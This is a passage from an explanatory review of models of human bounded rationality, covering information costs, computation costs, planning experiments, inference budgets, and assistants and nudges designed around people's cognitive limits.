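Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard situations are to tell apart, so if it describes people's limits, they should make mistakes equally often in any two situations with the same payoffs.

Dean and Neligh tested this on 23 people. One option paid $10 if there were 50 or fewer red balls, and the other paid $10 if there were more. The number of red balls varied around 50, with the widest range running from 41 to 60. The payoffs are the same with 41 red balls as with 50, so under a per-bit cost people should have been equally accurate in both cases, but accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each extra ball of the more common colour.

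The result depends on what people look at. In an earlier version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2017) also showed 24 people a grid of letters and asked them whether the most common letter came from the earlier or later part of a range of the alphabet. Neighbouring letters don't look especially alike, and the prediction from mutual information was roughly correct. Mutual information may therefore work reasonably well for buttons with clearly different labels, even though it fails for displays that differ by only one or two balls.

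Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, proposed a cost that allows for similarity. The modeller groups situations into overlapping neighbourhoods and adds up a separate cost for each one:

cost = Σ μᵢ · κᵢ · (expected reduction in entropy within neighbourhood i).

Here μᵢ is the probability that the situation belongs to neighbourhood i, and κᵢ is the price of information within it. In the version Dean and Neligh fitted, one neighbourhood contains every possible number of red balls, and each pair of adjacent numbers forms another. A person who always chose correctly would have to treat 50 and 51 completely differently, which has a high information cost because the two share a small neighbourhood. Letting the choice probabilities change gradually from one number to the next lowers that cost and puts most of the mistakes near 50.

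Neighbourhoods greatly improved the fit in the experiment on similarity, but they make no difference when there are only two possible situations. To fit the similarity and reward experiments together, Dean and Neligh needed both neighbourhoods and a more flexible response to rewards. They scored each model by its AIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. The AIC was 1,681 for mutual information, 1,675 with neighbourhoods alone, and 624 with neighbourhoods and a more general form of entropy. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) also conclude that the best cost function needs both features.

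Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, started from assumptions about what information should cost. Two independent pieces of evidence should cost the sum of their separate costs, and an investigation that has only a 50% chance of yielding its evidence should cost half as much as one that is sure to. Together with their other assumptions, this leads to

cost = Σ cᵢⱼ · D(evidence in situation i ‖ evidence in situation j),

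where the sum covers every ordered pair of different situations. The KL divergence D measures how well the evidence distinguishes j from i when i is the true situation, and cᵢⱼ is the price of making that distinction. A modeller can set a high price for telling 49 red balls from 51 and a low one for telling 10 from 90.

The formula's drawback is that it needs a separate cost for each ordered pair of situations. With 16 situations there are 240 pairs, so the modeller needs a rule for setting the costs, such as making them fall as the difference between two displays grows. The formula also gives complete certainty an infinite cost, which suits a noisy display better than a row of clear labels.

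Both proposals require the modeller to know which situations a particular person finds hard to tell apart. The payoffs and probabilities don't contain this information, so for an unfamiliar panel an assistant would have to get it elsewhere, for example by measuring how often people confuse two of the labels.

### Tasks with little to work out

In nearly all these experiments, people have to remember which key goes with a picture or judge what is on a screen. Someone who recognises the picture and remembers its key has nothing left to calculate. The labelled panel is a task of this kind, unlike tracing wires on a diagram. Lai and Gershman distinguish the complexity of a policy from the number of operations an algorithm takes. They note that planning with a model of the world takes more operations than relying on learned values, but does not necessarily lead to a more complex policy.

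The ball task comes closest to calculation, because people could count. In the experiment on rewards, some participants were nearly always right even for 5 points, some did little better than chance even for 95, and others became more accurate as the reward rose. The first two groups resemble the all-or-nothing choice between searching and guessing that a cost per step predicts on the unlabelled panel. Dean and Neligh did not model the steps of counting, so we can't tell from their results how many people were choosing between a full count and a glance.

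Chess involves much more calculation. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) used millions of online moves to compare the benefit of finding a better move by thinking longer with the cost of having less time for later moves. Highly skilled players balanced the two, but less skilled players spent too long on their moves. Players also departed further from rational inattention when they had less time. Howard measured the cost of attention in clock time, not in bits.

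## Do people behave as if they paid per step of thought?

To test a computation cost directly, a researcher needs a record of the steps in a person's thinking. Thinking leaves no such record, so psychologists use a method called Mouselab, in which a computer screen hides the values a person needs for a decision and each click reveals one. The clicks show what the person considered, in what order, and when they stopped. Mouselab-MDP is a version for planning, in which the hidden values belong to future steps. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), people pay a fee for each click, which stands in for the computation cost of considering a step.

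### Planning a route one click at a time

In one planning experiment, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Each of the 16 places in the web added or took away 5 or 10 points. The points were hidden until the person clicked on a place, and each click was followed by a three-second wait. The wait was the computation cost, and the researchers estimated from people's clicks how much each person minded it.

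The web had only eight possible routes, but people could click in more than 2.7 billion different orders, so the researchers could learn far more about people's thinking from their clicks than from the route they chose. The researchers worked out the optimal policy for the meta-level decision problem of choosing where to look next and when to stop. Under this policy, most clicks explore whichever route looks best so far. People did this on 82% of their clicks, compared with 52% for random clicking and between 75% and 100% for the optimal policy, depending on the cost of a click. They earned 0.92 points less than the most they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random.

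People's decisions to stop were less precise than the optimal policy's. The optimal policy stops mainly when the best route is well ahead of the next best, and this lead affected people's decisions only about a third as much.

The one-step-ahead rule predicted the clicks badly. A simple habit of always exploring the best route so far predicted them much better. The optimal policy gave the best predictions for 45 people, versions of the habit for 41, and other models for nine. Because the habit is nearly optimal in this web, the experiment could not show whether people were adapting to the task or would have clicked this way anywhere.

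A second experiment, with 298 people, separated these possibilities by changing which step of each route had the largest gains and losses. It was best to compare all the first steps if the largest amounts came first, and to follow one route to its end before starting another if they came last. People changed the order of their clicks accordingly, which no single habit would predict.

In a third experiment, people could click anywhere. When the largest values were at the ends of the routes, people most often started there. When every place had the same range of values, starting with the first step was as good as starting with the second under the optimal policy, but people strongly preferred the first. They lost little by this. Their preference suggests that thinking about a route out of order takes extra effort, which a model with the same cost for every click leaves out. In a fourth experiment,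 people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices. They looked ahead out of order only 7% of the time, more often when it was more useful.

The optimal policy predicted people's clicks better than any combination of simple rules in seven of the eight environments, although in the road-trip task it had to be adjusted for people's preference for planning forwards. However, *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) cites earlier research in which even extensive practice did not bring people close to the best strategy in a web where every place had the same range of values. Finding the best strategy is also exponentially harder than finding the best route, and researchers do not yet know how people who plan well find a good strategy so quickly.

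### Choosing between hidden bets

The largest test of this kind is in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022). In it, 2,368 people repeatedly chose one of six gambles, whose payoffs depended on which of four outcomes occurred. They could see the probabilities of the outcomes, but had to click to reveal each of the 24 payoffs. The experiment had 50 versions, which differed in the fee per click, the size of the payoffs and how unequal the probabilities were.

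People adjusted to these differences much as the optimal policy did. As the fee rose, they relied more on the recently discovered rule of taking the first gamble that pays enough on the most likely outcome. With more at stake, they more often went on to check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they more often compared all the gambles on that outcome alone.

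However, people earned only 57% as many points as the optimal policy and made 3.8 fewer clicks on average. Krueger and colleagues divided the gap in points between four causes:

| Cause | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong procedure for the problem | 63.0% |
| Hidden costs of clicking and thinking | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right procedure imperfectly | 7.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble, given what they had seen | 6.8% |

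More than half of the first share came from people who gambled without looking at any payoffs when looking at some would have been worthwhile. To estimate the second share, Krueger and colleagues gave the optimal policy an extra cost per click, just large enough that it gathered as much information on average as people did. They acknowledge that people might instead be looking at less than they should.

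A small effort that researchers don't measure can change whether a person should search or guess. Suppose each inspection of the unlabelled panel has a fee of 0.10, and tracing the wire takes effort worth another 0.02 to the person. The total of 0.12 is above the threshold of 1/9, so the person should guess, and will find coffee 6% of the time. A researcher who counted only the fee would expect a full search and a 100% success rate. If this effort varies a lot between people, some of the blind gambling in the experiment may have been sensible, and a single average value for the effort would not reveal this.

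### Breaking a task into parts

People also reduce the work of planning by breaking a task into parts. Someone walking from a new workplace to the post office might first head for a café they know, because the rest of the route is easy from there. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) proposed that people choose such subgoals to make the route and the search for it as short as possible. Their model subtracts one point for each step of the route and one for each step of the search.

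The best subgoal depends on how the person searches. Correa and colleagues considered three main methods:

- Breadth-first search checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. It has to remember all the places it has visited.
- Iterative deepening follows one route at a time up to a maximum length, then starts again with a higher maximum. It takes more steps, but has to remember only the current route.
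- A random walk wanders until it reaches the goal.

On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work for the first two methods but increased it for the random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal.

In the experiment, 806 people learned to find their way around one of 30 networks, each with eight places. They could see only the connections from their current location, though a full map appeared between some trials. Afterwards, Correa and colleagues asked which places they would use as subgoals on particular journeys, and which one place they would like to be able to teleport to. The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random choice did.

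| Account | Subgoals | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost with iterative deepening | 5,183 | 156 |
| Search cost with breadth-first search | 4,413 | 55 |
| Search cost with a random walk | 687 | 40 |
| Shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 | 114 |
| Dividing the network into regions | 3,679 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited each place | 3,223 | 103 |
| How often a place lies on the shortest routes | 5,598 | 307 |

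The fourth account is the closest to an information cost, because its parts are the ones that allow the shortest description of the best routes. A search cost with iterative deepening predicted the answers better. The comparison is not entirely even, because the description-based account divides the network into groups of places, and Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn these groups into subgoals.

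The last account, which did best, favours places that lie on many shortest routes, a property known as betweenness centrality. Its predictions are very similar to those of iterative deepening, so people may use something like it as a shortcut to reduce the searching they have to do. But calculating betweenness centrality exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which people probably don't do. Correa and colleagues could not determine which search method people used, or how they estimated which places were central.

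The answers were also only modestly related to what people did. When a journey had several shortest routes, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75% of the time, and choosing among those routes at random would have given 71%. *A space of goals* (2022) offers an alternative explanation, in which subgoals lower the information cost of a route. For example, a walker looking for a hut by a stream in fog may deliberately aim to one side of it, so that on reaching the stream they know which way to turn. A good subgoal can reduce both search and information, so people's use of subgoals is not by itself evidence for one kind of cost over the other.

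### Looking further ahead with practice

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied search without clicks. Participants played a game like noughts and crosses on a board of four rows and nine columns, aiming to get four pieces in a row. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible positions. In their model, the player judges positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising moves first. The player also drops unpromising moves and sometimes overlooks a feature.

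The model predicted 41% of moves exactly in games between people. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted it only to people's moves, but it also predicted response times (with an average correlation of 0.35) and where people looked on the board (0.54). The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives and found that removing the search made its predictions worse.

By the end of five sessions, 30 players were looking about one move further ahead and playing faster. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on average, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. They found the same two trends in 1,000 users of a mobile app. In their commentary *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in a long debate about whether experts mainly search further or recognise more patterns. The two may be connected. Experienced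 players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing the important features more clearly lets them evaluate more positions per second. If so, practice lowers the cost of each step, and an estimate of c from someone's first games will soon be out of date.

Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They looked about 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead. A larger inference budget therefore does not guarantee better choices, although it would on the panel.

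The estimates of depth, between four and six moves, are less certain than the trends. The model stops searching at a random point, often long after its chosen move has stopped changing. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth is lower. Van Opheusden and colleagues could not determine from people's moves how confident players needed to be before they stopped searching, but players looked further ahead with experience under a range of assumptions about that level of confidence.

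### Short answers to hard problems

None of these tasks varies the amount of computation while holding the bits in the answer fixed, but problems from computer science do this well. In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the person has to decide whether any selection of items is worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. The answer is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit.

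Suppose six items are worth $100 in total, and the best selection within a weight limit is worth $60. A person is asked whether any selection within the limit is worth at least a target amount. If the target is $20, they will quickly find one. If the target is $61, the answer is no, but they may have to rule out most of the 64 possible selections to be sure. Both answers are a single yes or no, so a cost per bit of the answer is the same for both targets.

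In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested people on three tasks of this kind, keeping the problems within each task the same size. Randomly generated problems are hardest for computers, on average, when they are about equally likely to have a solution or not. The researchers compared these hard problems with easier ones that almost always or almost never have a solution.

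| Task | Time limit | Average accuracy | Odds of a correct answer, easy compared with hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a short enough route through 20 cities? | 40 seconds | 85% | 8 times higher |
| Can the switches be set so that every light comes on? | 110 seconds | 87% | 5 times higher |
| Is there a valuable enough selection of six items? | 25 seconds | 83% | 4 times higher |

In the first two tasks, where people could answer early, they spent about 5 and 16 seconds longer on the hard problems but got more of them wrong. This is difficult to explain with a constant penalty per bit. If yes and no are equally likely, the answers of a person who is right 95% of the time carry 0.71 bits about the correct answer, while those of a person who is right 75% of the time carry 0.19. People's answers therefore carried the fewest bits on the problems that took longest, whereas in Lai and Gershman's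 experiments, people who used more bits took longer.

Information costs may explain part of the result. The easy problems have either a very low target, which makes yes the likely answer, or a very high one, which makes no likely. A person could therefore adopt a different default for each and need few bits to correct it. But they would have to compare the target with the total value of the items before choosing the default, and that comparison is itself a computation.

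Franco and colleagues also measured the difficulty of individual problems. For the knapsack, they took the gap between the target and the most valuable selection that fits, and divided it by the total value of the items. In the example, the result is 0.40 for a target of $20 and 0.01 for $61. Measures of this kind explained 74% of the differences in average accuracy among route problems and 47% among knapsack problems, but only 17% among problems with switches.

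These measures come from the problem itself, so they largely avoid the objection that modellers can choose whichever mental operations fit the data. Franco and colleagues did not need to assume that people use a particular algorithm. But the measures predict only which problems people will find hard, not which steps people will take or when they will give up.

*The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024) found the same effect in a second knapsack experiment. Twenty people each worked on 56 problems in a brain scanner, and the odds of a correct answer were about three times higher for easy problems than for hard ones. The researchers expected regions associated with mental effort to be more active from early on in hard problems, but in two of the main regions the difference appeared only in the last quarter of the solving time.

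People also struggle when they have to find the best selection rather than answer yes or no. In *Not so smart?* (2023), they solved only half of such problems. The study measured difficulty by how many items a person must place correctly before they can complete the best selection by adding items in order of value per unit of weight. People did worse as this number rose. The study also found that "smart" drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality, so counting steps is not enough to predict success.

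Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that if someone's choices match the solution to an intractable problem, that person has somehow solved it. They are replying to economists, who often say that people choose only "as if" they maximised utility, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could do the calculation. Ten goods can form 1,024 baskets, and an American supermarket stocks over 40,000 goods. The same reply applies to information costs when the best choice is hard to compute, because saying that people act "as if" they bought bits of information doesn't explain how they got them.

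### From clicks back to thoughts

The click experiments provide the most detailed evidence for computation costs, but clicking differs from thinking. The researcher sets a fee or delay for each click, and people can see what it is. The screen also keeps revealed values in view, so the experiments leave out the extra steps that forgetting can cause. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (2022) acknowledges that observing people this way might change how they decide.

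Some evidence comes from tasks that don't charge a price per click. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), people chose a path across a display, and the researchers inferred from their movements how far ahead they planned and how often they revised the plan. Those who planned further ahead revised less often, as if each person could do only a limited number of calculations per step. This is consistent with a limit on computation but does not show the cost of a calculation.

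Researchers can set the price of a click, but a review by Otto et al. (2026) finds that they do not agree on why mental effort is costly at all. Different mental steps may also have different costs. In one experiment, people named the wages they would want for repeating memory tasks. Their answers suggested that taking in new items and protecting them from interference was costlier than holding more items at once.

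The other difficulty is that different procedures can lead to the same choices. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (2023) notes that older methods, which relied on people's final decisions, sometimes fitted conflicting models equally well. The unlabelled panel shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a group of people find coffee on their first press 56% of the time. At least three models predict this rate exactly:

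| Model | Success with 16 buttons | Average inspections with 16 buttons | Success with 8 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an inference budget of 8 | 56% | 6.25 | 100% |
| Eight people in 15 search fully and the rest guess | 56% | 4.5 | At least 59% |
| Everyone has an information cost with β = 2.96 | 56% | Not specified | 73% |

These calculated figures suggest two ways to tell the models apart. Recording the inspections could distinguish the first two models, because nobody makes more than eight in the first, while in the second some people make none and others make up to 15. Without that record, a researcher could give the same people a panel with eight buttons. The second model predicts at least 59% on that panel, because some people who guessed among 16 buttons may find it worthwhile to search among eight.

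## Which kind of model predicts people better when a helper must anticipate them?

An assistant usually sees what a person does but has no record, such as clicks, of how they decided. It has to infer both what the person wants and what limits them from their actions alone, and a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out, but not longer, the person goes to the blue star instead. Neither route's value has changed, so an assistant that relied on the Boltzmann rule might conclude that the person now prefers blue.

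### Inferring goals and budgets together

Jacob and colleagues assume that the person runs some kind of search until their inference budget n runs out. The budget can differ between people and from one decision to the next, so each person or group has a probability P(n) for every possible budget. The chance of an action a in situation s is then

P(a|s) = Σ P(n) · P(a|s, R, n),

where the sum covers all budgets and R stands for the rewards the person is pursuing. The assistant looks for the R and P(n) that best explain the actions it has seen.

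Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate simulation for every budget by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any step and still give an answer. Each step builds on the one before, so a single run of 20 steps also shows what the person would have done after 1, 2 or 10.

For example, suppose only the tea button on the panel has a label, and the person has a wiring diagram for the other 15. The assistant assumes that they value only tea and coffee, one at 1 and the other at ½, and considers either preference equally likely. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 3, someone who prefers tea presses the tea button 52% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee presses it 12% of the time. If the person presses tea, the assistant becomes 82% sure that they prefer it.

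Now suppose the person has time for 0, 4 or 14 inspections of the diagram, each with a probability of one third. Someone who prefers tea presses tea straight away. Someone who prefers coffee presses tea if they run out of inspections, which happens 100% of the time with 0 inspections, 73% with 4 and 0% with 14, or 58% on average. An assistant that sees the person press tea should therefore be only 63% sure that they prefer it. The probability that the person had time for 14 inspections also falls from 33% to 21%, so the assistant learns about the person's limits as well as their tastes.

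### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues compared inference budgets with other models in three settings. In the first, simulated agents moved through a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. An agent with a budget of n looked n moves ahead, judged the places it could reach by their distance from the exits, and favoured moves that led towards the best one. The five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The budget model predicted 44% of their moves, the Boltzmann rule predicted 20%, and a model that assumed every agent had a budget of 20 predicted 16%.

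The budget model also recovered the five budgets almost exactly, whereas the estimates of β did not differ significantly between agents. But the agents were already following the budget model, so this test shows that the method can find budgets where they exist. It is not evidence that people have them.

The second setting used records of 948 games between people. In each round, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. "Purple" is a poor description if two of the colours are purple, so a speaker who thinks about the listener might say "blue" instead. The number of steps of reasoning about the other player is n. A literal speaker does none, while a more careful one considers how a literal listener would interpret each word. The rival model always used one step, and a temperature determined how strongly the speaker favoured clear descriptions.

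The third setting was online chess. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves, and it correctly predicted 42.06% of moves in new games. They then added a search that repeatedly extends promising lines of play and evaluates n positions. With a fixed budget of n = 100, accuracy rose to 43.64%. They also fitted budgets separately for groups of players and groups of games, to allow for differences between them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the two settings with human data.

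| What the model predicted | How the data were grouped | Inference budget | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour the speaker meant | Players' skill | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colour the speaker meant | Difficulty of the round | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Colour the listener chose | Players' skill | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Colour the listener chose | Difficulty of the round | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Chess move | Player's rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |
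| Chess move | Opponent's rating | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Chess move | Time allowed | 44.15 | 43.61 |

The gains on human data are small, and in the colour game they depend on the grouping. Inference budgets did better when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill and worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the budget model was worse at predicting what the speaker meant than a model that assumes everyone is literal, which was right 83.3% of the time. The test data contained about 4,700 rounds, so the 0.1-point lead in the first row is about five rounds.

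In chess, the budget model was ahead in every comparison, by 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points. That is about 40 to 65 extra correct predictions in 12,040 moves, and the published table has no margins of error. The rival in chess was a parameter that weighs the network's imitation of human moves against the values found by searching, rather than a temperature. Its settings range from ignoring the search and following the default policy to trusting the search completely. Like an information cost, this parameter pulls choices towards a default, but within a model that already searches. The chess result therefore compares two ways of adjusting a search, and is weak evidence on whether a computation cost predicts people better than an information cost.

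A clearer benefit is that the estimated budgets vary in sensible ways. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, the weakest players were always literal, while stronger players sometimes reasoned about the listener. When Jacob and colleagues grouped rounds by difficulty, this reasoning appeared only in the hardest ones. The temperatures showed no such clear pattern. The rival parameter in chess followed the same trend more weakly, with stronger players relying more on search.

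An assistant could use these patterns to expect less planning from someone in a hurry. But Jacob and colleagues estimated budgets for groups, so we don't know how well the method would work for one person. They also used the same network to judge positions for players of every rating. Better players probably judge positions more accurately and search further, as van Opheusden and colleagues found in their simpler board game. If so, the differences in estimated budgets may partly reflect differences in judgement.

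### Proposals that a person has to check

People's limits also affect how they respond to help. A programmer might reject a sweeping rewrite of their code because it would take too long to check, then accept a small patch that improves it less. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, designed an assistant that accounts for such limits. It proposes a change, the person accepts or rejects it, and the assistant updates its estimates of what they want and how much they can check.

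Their simulated person follows the information model with two possible actions, accepting and rejecting. The default policy leans towards rejection, more strongly for proposals that are further from the current state. If a proposal d steps away would improve matters by ΔV, then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ΔV − ρd²])),

where ρ measures how quickly checking gets harder with distance. The person is more likely to accept than reject if the improvement is greater than ρd².

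Zhu and colleagues derive this formula from KL divergence, using a default biased against distant proposals. The same formula also describes someone with an even default who subtracts a computation cost of ρd² from the benefit of accepting, so a good fit to people's answers would not show which kind of cost they face. The two interpretations make different predictions if β changes while the default or the cost stays fixed. As β falls towards zero, the person with the biased default falls back on it and rejects nearly all distant proposals, while the person with the computation cost accepts half of them.

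The formula also implies that a rejection can be useful to the assistant. Suppose β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the improvement equals the distance. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal two steps away, but the assistant learns most about ρ from a proposal about three steps away, which the person would accept only 17% of the time. It learns little from a nearby proposal, because almost anyone can check it easily, or from a very distant one, because almost anyone would reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative distance is one where rejection is more likely than acceptance.

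The experiment tested the assistant on simulated people in a network where a short corridor leads to four branches. Each person wanted to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant had five proposals to get them there without knowing which branch it was. The table shows how often different assistants succeeded when checking was difficult (ρ = 0.30).

| Assistant | Success |
|---|---|
| Proposes places at random | 9.5% |
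| Picks the place with the highest expected value, ignoring how hard it is to check | 0% |
| Looks one proposal ahead, assuming typical limits | 20% |
| Looks one proposal ahead and learns the person's limits | 21.5% |
| Looks two proposals ahead, learns the person's limits and plans for what each answer will teach it | 51.5% |
| The same, but doesn't plan for what answers will teach it | 76.5% |
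| Looks two proposals ahead and already knows the person's goal and limits | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues' assistant succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the best assistant that looked only one proposal ahead. Both used the same model of the person, so the difference came from planning further ahead. A simpler version that ignored what it would learn from future answers did better still. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the answers were informative anyway, so the assistant had little need to plan for them. In a second task, where learning from the first answer was essential, the full assistant succeeded 81.5% of the time and the simpler version 55.5%. In the network, the full assistant had no advantage over the best one-step assistant when checking was easier (ρ = 0.18).

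The full assistant did well mainly by breaking a long journey into parts. At first, the end of the preferred branch is six steps away and offers a gain of 9.5, so the person accepts it only 21% of the time. A place four steps along the same route offers a gain of 5.5, and they accept it 67% of the time. From there, they accept the end of the branch 94% of the time. The two proposals together succeed 63% of the time, three times as often as a single direct one. Splitting the journey helps because the cost of checking a proposal grows with the square of its distance, and 4² + 2² is 20, while 6² is 36. If the cost grew in proportion to distance, splitting the journey would not reduce the total.

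### Reminders and directions

An earlier assistant by the same three researchers models a limit on memory instead. It helps the simulated people in the T-shaped maze, whose memories of what they have seen fade at a rate θ. To estimate θ, the assistant simulates several versions of what the person might still remember for each of many possible values, and gives more weight to the versions that predict the person's moves. Zhu and colleagues report that the average error in the estimate fell by 90% after 45 observed steps and by 95% after 78. During the observations, a θ of 0.4 could be hard to distinguish from one of 0.6 because they lead to similar moves.

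At each step, the assistant could do nothing, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go. Reminders had a small cost and directions a larger one. After training, the assistant chose different help for different people:

- It rarely helped people with good memories (θ up to 0.3).
- It gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful people (θ from 0.4 to 0.8), often reminding them just before they had to choose an arm of the maze.
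- It relied more on directions for people with very poor memories (θ of 0.9 or more), who would probably forget a reminder immediately.

A Boltzmann model could represent all these people as making noisy choices, but the noise alone would give the assistant no reason to prefer a reminder to a direction. A model of how people go wrong can therefore be more useful than one that only predicts how often they do. The assistant also needs to know how people respond to help, and Zhu and colleagues made strong assumptions about this. Their simulated people always believe reminders, and they follow directions only when the entropy of their own choice is above a fixed threshold. The assistant also knows the maze's layout, where the reward is and how memories fade. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

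In both cases, the simulated people obey the model that the assistant uses, so the results show what an assistant could gain from a correct model, but not which kind of cost describes real people. Researchers could learn more by swapping the simulated people, so that the memory-aware assistant helps people with an information cost and the proposal-making assistant helps people who forget. This would show how quickly each kind of help gets worse when the model is wrong.

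Many assistants don't model the user's cognitive limits. In their comparison of earlier methods, Zhu and colleagues put AssistanceZero (2025), a method for solving large assistance games, in this group.

### Nudges designed from a model

Experiments with real people on nudges provide more direct evidence. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose as before. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) treats a nudge as a change to someone's meta-level decision problem. Making one piece of information easier to examine lowers the computation cost of considering it, so a person who thinks efficiently should look there first. A computer can then search for the cost reductions that would help the person most.

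They tested the idea on 150 online participants, who chose between six gambles. Each gamble's payoff depended on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Some payoffs were visible from the start, and participants could reveal each of the others with one to four clicks, at a point per click. In half the games, a computer used the model to decide where to remove up to six points of clicking costs. In the other half, it took two points off the cost of revealing each of three randomly chosen payoffs.

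People earned an average of 89.66 points with the designed reductions and 81.55 with the random ones. With the designed reductions, they chose better gambles and used fewer points on clicks (3.48 compared with 3.99). The reductions helped even though the model behind them described people imperfectly. To keep the calculations manageable, Callaway and colleagues assumed that people follow the one-step-ahead rule, which predicted clicks badly in the later experiments on planning routes.

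This is good evidence that a computation cost can guide useful help, but the conditions favoured the model. The researchers set the cost of each click themselves, so they knew most of what a real assistant would have to infer. The computer also knew the hidden payoffs when it chose which ones to make cheaper to reveal. An assistant that knew them could simply recommend the best gamble. Callaway and colleagues add that people might guess a nudge's purpose and respond to that, a possibility their model leaves out.

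They extended the approach in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), which tests a similar model on three common nudges: default options, suggestions and highlighted information. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, describe these experiments and give estimates from the human data. People chose between baskets holding different numbers of prizes, and each prize was worth a known number of points. The contents were hidden, and revealing each number had a cost.

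| Nudge | Effect on people's behaviour | Average points without and with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Offering the basket with the most prizes as a default | Chose it 88% of the time, up from 51% | 160.9 and 174.9 |
| Suggesting a basket at the start | Chose it 37% of the time | 171.0 and 172.1 |
| Making one prize's numbers cheaper to reveal | Looked there first 81% of the time, up from 58% | 169.2 and 178.8 |

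An information cost could also explain the effect of the default option, if the offer multiplied the basket's odds in the default policy by about seven. That would raise the chance of choosing the basket from 51% to 88%. With a computation cost, people accept the offer because it saves them clicks and the basket is likely to be good. The effect of cheaper numbers is harder to explain with a single cost per bit, because the nudge lowers the cost of only some information. A modeller would need a separate cost for each kind of information, as in the cost function of Pomatto and colleagues.

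In the last experiment, six of the 25 hidden numbers were revealed at the start. People earned 162.7 points when a computer chose all six at random, 169.8 when three of the six were the most extreme values, and 174.5 when the model chose three of the six instead. Choosing a basket at random would have earned 150. The model's choices therefore earned people almost 12 points more than random selection, but less than five more than the simple rule of revealing extreme values. The experiment didn't test nudges designed with a rival model of people, so it can't show whether a model with an information cost would have worked as well.

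A helper could also use a language model to predict what people will do. Cherep and colleagues gave the same game to eight language models, the newest from early 2025. Four accepted the default at least 99% of the time, compared with 88% for people. All eight followed early suggestions 62% to 99% of the time, much more often than people did. Showing the models examples of human games made some look up information more like people do, but did not remove their oversensitivity to nudges. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply. An assistant's designers would still need to compare a newer model's choices with people's before using it to predict what people will do.

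### What a fair comparison would need

In helping tasks, models based on computation costs have the best results with real people, but the researchers built those costs into the tasks and did not test a model based on information costs. A fair comparison would fit both kinds of model to the same people, with the same number of free parameters, and then test the models on interfaces those people had not used before.

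The tasks would also have to vary bits and steps separately. Suppose a deadline gives someone time to trace four wires on a panel of 16 unlabelled buttons, and they succeed 31% of the time. A researcher could explain this with an inference budget of 4, a fixed penalty per bit with β = 1.92, or a hard limit of 0.42 bits. Each model has one parameter and fits that rate exactly. The next table shows what the models predict when the panel changes but the deadline doesn't.

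| Panel | Inference budget of 4 | Fixed price per bit | Hard limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 buttons, tracing one wire at a time | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| The same panel, with coffee worth twice as much | 31% | 76% | 31% |
| 16 buttons, with each inspection ruling out half of those left | 100% | 31% | 31% |
| 7 buttons, tracing one wire at a time | 71% | 53% | 46% |

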